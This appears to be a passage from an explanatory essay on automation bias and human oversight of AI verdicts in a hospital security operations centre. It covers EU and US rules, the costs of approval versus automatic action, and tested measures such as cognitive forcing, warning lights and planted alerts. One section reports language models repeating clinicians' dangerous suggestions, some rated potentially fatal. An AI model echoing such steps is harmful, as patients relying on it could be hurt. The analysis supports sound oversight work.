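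A system can still be classed as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems include software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, because a flag can itself bring delay and further scrutiny. They exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler if the handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But most people in the Theta experiment never opened a source, so a requirement to review is poor evidence that handlers actually do it. These examples may change before the guidelines are final.

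Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has to assess. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their AI training.

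### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exemption is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

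An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled out one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 also prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

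The ruling concerned a score that passed from one company to another, and the Court did not say how much review a person inside a single organisation must do. European data protection authorities addressed that in guidelines from 2018, which require more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An approver who sees only an AI's summary would struggle to meet this standard.

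Ending an employee's session probably doesn't affect them enough to fall under Article 22, but suspending them because an AI rated them a likely insider threat might. The SOC's authority to contain a threat shouldn't extend to judging the employee, which calls for a different decision-maker and different evidence.

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft had dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. The existing rules stay in force until the institutions agree on a final text, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*.

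### US rules on clinical decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the radiology tools above need FDA oversight.

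The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version discussed automation bias and excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because a clinician in a hurry has little chance to consider other information. That concern applies to much of emergency triage.

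The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation, and Article 14 depends on whether overseers can override the system. Both conditions can be met even if a nurse did not check a particular recommendation.

### When approval becomes a formality

If an AI asks to disable an account and the approver sees only the AI's summary of the evidence, the approver can catch an error only if the summary contradicts itself or conflicts with something the approver already knows. Suppose the approver accepts 98% of justified requests and 97% of mistaken ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so it adds a delay and a signature but provides almost no evidence that the request is justified.

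Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, expects the problem to grow as AI takes over routine cell classification, because pathologists will get less practice and become less able to notice its mistakes. The argument is plausible, but Gitau offers no measurements to support it.

How often people override automated systems in real use varies widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

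Neither figure shows by itself whether people were reviewing carefully. Clinicians may override most drug alerts because most are irrelevant, and clerks may accept nearly every classification because nearly every one is right. To interpret the rates, one also needs to know how often the system is wrong:

minimum share of mistaken requests approved = (error rate − rejection rate) ÷ error rate

If 10% of an AI's requests are mistaken and the approver rejects 2% of all requests, at least 80% of the mistaken ones are approved. The share is higher if some of the rejected requests were justified. A SOC can calculate this from its approval log and a fully investigated sample of requests, without asking approvers how carefully they read.

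An approver who can't check the evidence may still be useful. The clinical manager on call probably can't tell whether a sign-in log shows an intruder, but may know that the account controls tonight's drug dispensing. That is a good reason to reject or delay the request, even if the AI is right about the intruder. The hospital should therefore have an analyst check the evidence and a manager judge the consequences. If the manager has to sign off on both, the manager takes the blame for an error that only the analyst could have found.

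### When waiting does more harm

Requiring approval can also be dangerous. In March 2021, attackers got into the network of Ireland's public health service through an infected spreadsheet. According to a review by the consultancy PwC, antivirus software on the first infected computer detected two common hacking tools on 31 March, but it was set to report threats without blocking them. The attackers launched ransomware 44 days later. The health service then switched off all its IT systems, staff went back to paper, and recovery took about four months.

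Blocking the tools might only have made the attackers try others, and people reviewing a disaster naturally find moments when someone could have prevented it. But failing to block them was a serious mistake to risk, because blocking two programs on one computer would have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

In 2023, the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks raised deaths among older and disabled American patients already in hospital from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. This is a reason to act fast against an intruder, but also a reason not to shut systems down too readily, because patients lose much the same services whether an attacker or the hospital turns them off.

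For each action, the expected harm from waiting can be compared with the harm from acting on a false alarm. Suppose approval takes 30 minutes, and a real intruder would do damage worth 20 hours of work in that time. If the probability that the intruder is real is 8%, the expected damage from waiting is 1.6 hours of work. The table assumes that each action would prevent all of that damage, and that someone reverses a mistaken action as soon as the review is over.

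| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false | Expected cost of false alarms (92%) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | 5 minutes | 4.6 minutes | Act now |
| Disable the account | 2 hours | 1.8 hours | Wait for approval |
| Shut down the records system | 2,000 hours | 1,840 hours | Wait for approval |

Ending the session is worthwhile even if it prevents only a tenth of the damage. Disabling the account is a close call, but it becomes worthwhile if the log entry from the earlier example raises the probability to 47%. Waiting would then lose 9.4 hours, compared with about 1.1 hours for false alarms, and the hospital could let software disable the account automatically. The permission would still come from the manager who approved the rule, and the evidence would only show that the rule's conditions had been met. On these figures, which leave out any harm to patients,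 an automatic shutdown of the records system would be justified only at a probability of about 99% or higher.

Automatic action is defensible when the harm from waiting exceeds the harm from a mistake, staff can reverse the action before its effects become permanent, and a named person has accepted responsibility for the rule. The software should notify someone who can reverse the action, and any restriction it imposes should expire unless that person renews it. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can last all weekend because nobody reviewed it.

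Attackers can exploit automatic responses too. If suspicious sign-ins are enough to disable an account, an attacker can fake them for every doctor in the emergency department and lock them all out. Each account would be easy to restore, but losing thirty at once could harm patients. The rule therefore needs to limit how many accounts the software may disable without a person's approval.

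## Measures against overreliance

Limits on automatic action reduce the harm from a wrong verdict, but they don't help an analyst notice the error. Measures meant to help with this can act before the AI's advice appears, while the analyst reads it, or after the analyst has decided. Most controlled tests of these measures used flight simulators, online experiments or written medical cases, so their relevance to a SOC is partly a guess. The measures can also lead people to reject good advice, which a test won't show if it counts only the wrong advice they followed.

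### Teaching people about the bias

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka had 144 students do the flight-simulator task, alone or in pairs, with a monitor that gave six wrong directives. The experimenters told one group that they could check the monitor against the gauges, and told a second and third group that they had to. They also explained omission and commission errors to the third group, and how to avoid them.

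The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The order to verify made no clear difference without the explanation, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive. None of the training reduced omission errors, possibly because there was no directive to remind people of the lesson.

The explanation probably took only a few minutes, so it is one of the quickest measures available. The students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the experiment tested them soon after the lesson, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial did worse when the advice was wrong.

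### Judging before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption at the moment of decision that pushes someone to think the problem through. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before researchers applied the idea to AI advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to show it.

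| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. Forcing could still be worthwhile in a SOC if it makes analysts more cautious about "benign" verdicts. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

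The experiment provides only indirect evidence for its best-known finding, that people dislike the designs that work. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones but were about as willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78). The evidence of dislike is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least. They may have liked a system less because they had caught it making mistakes.

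Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thought. In the half of participants who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57%. In the other half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Only the first group got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points), so the evidence that forcing helps the second group less is weak. Only the first group liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

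A SOC could ask analysts to enter a rough probability that an alert is malicious before they see the AI's verdict. At 20 seconds per alert, this would take 20 minutes of a 60-alert shift. It would also record the analysts' initial judgments, which the SOC needs to measure how much they rely on the AI.

### When early advice helps

Seeing the AI's advice first sometimes improves diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it.

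The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), though this too could be due to chance. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found large gains in accuracy, both when physicians made their own diagnosis first and when they worked with the AI from the start.

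These results are compatible with the argument that physicians should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% alone, so anything that moved physicians towards its answers would usually have helped, and deferring to a better adviser can be the right policy. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show how much harm early advice does when it is wrong.

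Recording a first judgment can also bias the AI's advice if the judgment is given to the AI. Physicians who answered first in Everett's trial pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how clinicians' notes affected 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When a clinician's notes lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the notes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26% of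 the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

SOC software should therefore store the analyst's first judgment without showing it to the AI. Good notes improved the models' answers in the same experiment, partly because the models copied from them, so an analyst could still share their reasoning after the AI has given its verdict.

### Accuracy figures and warning lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the best trial of warnings on professionals, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

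The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

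According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's colour depends on the average of the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three raters is therefore the same model that gave the advice.

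The trial can't show which cue worked, because the treatment group saw both. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less cautious in general, but only the light can help them identify which recommendation to doubt. A trial with four groups (neither cue, each cue alone, and both) would separate the effects.

The lights may also have looked better than they would in practice because people planted the errors that the raters judged. In real use, the errors come from the model itself, and other models may make the same ones. For example, the old "noisy machine" note on the finance laptop could mislead all three raters as easily as it misled the adviser.

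Suppose a SOC has 1,000 "benign" verdicts, six of them wrong, and the warning models flag 10% of the correct ones. The table compares what an alert without a warning means in two cases. In the first, the warning models catch 80% of the errors. In the second, they repeat half of the errors and catch 80% of the rest.

| | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts flagged | 4.8 | 2.4 |
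| Wrong verdicts not flagged | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Chance of an intrusion if there is no warning | 0.13% | 0.40% |

In the earlier example of when to stop investigating, another one-hour check was worthwhile above 0.25%. An analyst could therefore close an alert that has no warning in the first case but should keep checking in the second, even though the warning light looks the same in both. In either case, the SOC pays for three model ratings per alert and has to handle about 99 false warnings.

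### Evidence beside each claim

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, making checks easier should help more than reminders. In the Theta experiment, even links that most participants never clicked reduced agreement with wrong answers. A SOC can display the log entry beside the sentence that relies on it, along with the search that found it and the period searched. In the laptop case, the claim about the deployment tool would appear next to an entry showing that an email attachment started the command. Analysts could also see when a claim had no supporting entry.

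In medicine, the equivalent of showing evidence beside each claim is marking an area of the image. Han's participants looked at X-rays for longer when a card showed them where to look, but it isn't clear that their diagnoses improved. Evidence beside each claim also doesn't reveal facts that the explanation leaves out. Most of the work falls to the engineers who connect the explanation to the logs, so it hardly grows with the number of alerts.

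A more drastic option is for the AI to present the evidence without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared time-critical medical decisions made with no AI, with an AI summary of the information, and with a summary plus a recommendation. Across 816 decisions, the summary alone was neither clearly better than no AI nor clearly worse than the summary with a recommendation. Decision accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the recommendation was correct. The experiment therefore gives little reason to remove recommendations, at least for decisions like these.

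### An argument for the other verdict

An AI can also argue for the verdict it rejected, but the direct evidence that this reduces overreliance is weak. In Palod's experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain alternatives only when the AI's confidence is low. This saves reading time, but an analyst would see no alternatives when the AI is confidently wrong.

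A language model can write a plausible attack story for almost any harmless alert, so the story alone shouldn't make an analyst more suspicious. The story is useful if it predicts something the analyst can check. For instance, if an intrusion would mean that something other than the deployment tool started the command, the analyst can check the process log, which held the strongest evidence in the laptop example. A prediction like this takes a few seconds to read and is probably more useful than a second paragraph of argument.

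### Checks before closure and second readers

SOC software can prevent analysts from closing an alert until they have recorded certain checks, which sets the stopping rule before a persuasive explanation appears. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest lighter friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a measure of this kind, had no effect. A required check is more likely to help if the analyst must enter something found only in the evidence, such as the name of the program that started the command.

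The same requirement can have very different results, as two studies of surgical safety checklists show, though neither involved AI advice. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province began requiring hospitals to report their use of checklists. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, but the hospitals in the two studies also differed in many other ways.

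A second reader may not reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties. A SOC analyst who serves as second reader while handling their own queue is in much the same position.

A second reader would probably be more useful if they read the logs before seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's notes. Because this requires a second investigation, it roughly doubles the work, and few SOCs could do this for more than their most severe alerts.

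### Audits and planted alerts

An audit of closed alerts comes too late for the original decision, but it can show the SOC which verdicts it should stop trusting. Random samples contain few intrusions, so the SOC can sample more heavily where a miss would be worst and correct for this afterwards:

estimated missed intrusions = intrusions found ÷ share of alerts audited

Suppose a SOC has closed 1,000 alerts on sensitive machines and 9,000 on others. It audits 200 of the first group and finds two intrusions, which gives an estimate of 10 missed intrusions in that group (2 ÷ 0.20). It audits 90 of the second group and finds none, but this result is still compatible with a rate of about 3%, or some 300 missed intrusions. At an hour per alert, the audit takes 290 hours.

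Planted alerts take less work because the SOC already knows the answers. If analysts wrongly close 10 of 50 planted intrusions, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Each planted alert should come with a wrong "benign" verdict, ideally one the AI really produced, since an error written by a colleague may be easier or harder to spot. The software should reveal the test as soon as the analyst decides, and the test must not trigger any real containment.

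Planting alerts might also keep analysts more attentive. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports project images of fake weapons into luggage scans partly to keep screeners alert. If 0.6% of an analyst's sixty "benign" verdicts per shift are wrong, a real error appears about once every three shifts. One planted alert per shift would raise the share of wrong verdicts only to about 2%, so planting is likely to be more useful for measurement than for keeping analysts attentive.

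### Accountability for accuracy

People might check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulator made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

The effect was harder to produce in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Mosier and colleagues' *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes experiments with students and commercial pilots. It reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have caused the checking, or conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and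 to check.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested different ways of assigning responsibility to 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise the diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
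| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The result for shared responsibility could be due to chance, but the gain from the reminder is too large for that to be likely. A SOC could easily copy the reminder, since it appears only when the analyst's first judgment conflicts with the AI's verdict.

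The reminder may not have reduced overreliance, though. Physicians who got it changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. The cases came from a medical licensing exam, on which a model as recent as GPT-5.2 would probably do well, so much of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more good advice. Each group also had only 24 physicians, and a reminder that appears several times per shift may soon lose its effect.

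### A triage form for the laptop alert

The form below combines several of these measures. A field is labeled "tested" if an experiment measured something close to it, though not on SOC analysts, "inferred" if related experiments support it indirectly, and "untested" if it rests on reasoning alone.

| Field | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Encoded PowerShell command, then a connection to an outside server. Process log: an email attachment started the command. | Inferred: call screeners with their own information overrode many wrong scores |
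| AI's account | "Benign", 93%. Deployment tool: contradicted by the process log. Update due: confirmed. Known server: not checked. | Tested: links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| What would disprove it | Anything other than the deployment tool starting the command. Found. | Inferred: directions for checking an X-ray made people look longer |
| Probability of an intrusion | Before the AI's verdict: 38%. After: 16%. | Tested: forcing designs, including answering first, reduced overreliance, but early advice sometimes helped |
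| Severity | High. The laptop can approve payments, and a missed intrusion could cost 500 hours of work. | Inferred: security officials could weigh probability separately from the quality of the evidence |
| Action | Escalate to tier 2. Ask to disconnect the laptop. | Untested |
| Approver | Analyst for escalating, shift lead for disconnecting. | Untested |

The analyst fills in the observations and the first probability before seeing the AI's verdict. The probabilities come from the first laptop example, with the evidence in the opposite order. The process log alone gives 38%, and the "benign" verdict then lowers this to 16%. But the log contradicts the AI's main reason for that verdict, so the analyst could reasonably give it less weight and stay closer to 38%. Either probability is high enough to justify escalation.

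An analyst with sixty alerts and an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. If the full form adds four minutes, using it on every alert would take half the shift. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more intrusions it catches. Suppose 0.6% of "benign" verdicts are wrong, a miss costs 500 hours, and the form leads analysts to catch an extra 10% of the intrusions behind those verdicts:

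expected saving = 0.006 × 0.10 × 500 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes

That is well worth the four minutes the form takes. Under the same assumptions, the form saves time overall whenever a miss would take up more than about 110 hours. But if it catches only an extra 2%, it saves 3.6 minutes and isn't worth filling in even for the finance laptop. The SOC could estimate the actual percentage by planting test alerts and comparing analysts who use the form with those who don't.

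As a compromise, the SOC could use the full form only for severe alerts and ask analysts for just the first probability on the rest. With ten severe alerts in a shift of sixty, this would take about 57 minutes, the time an analyst would otherwise spend on seven alerts. The SOC would need to hire more analysts, retire some noisy detection rules or leave those seven alerts unread.
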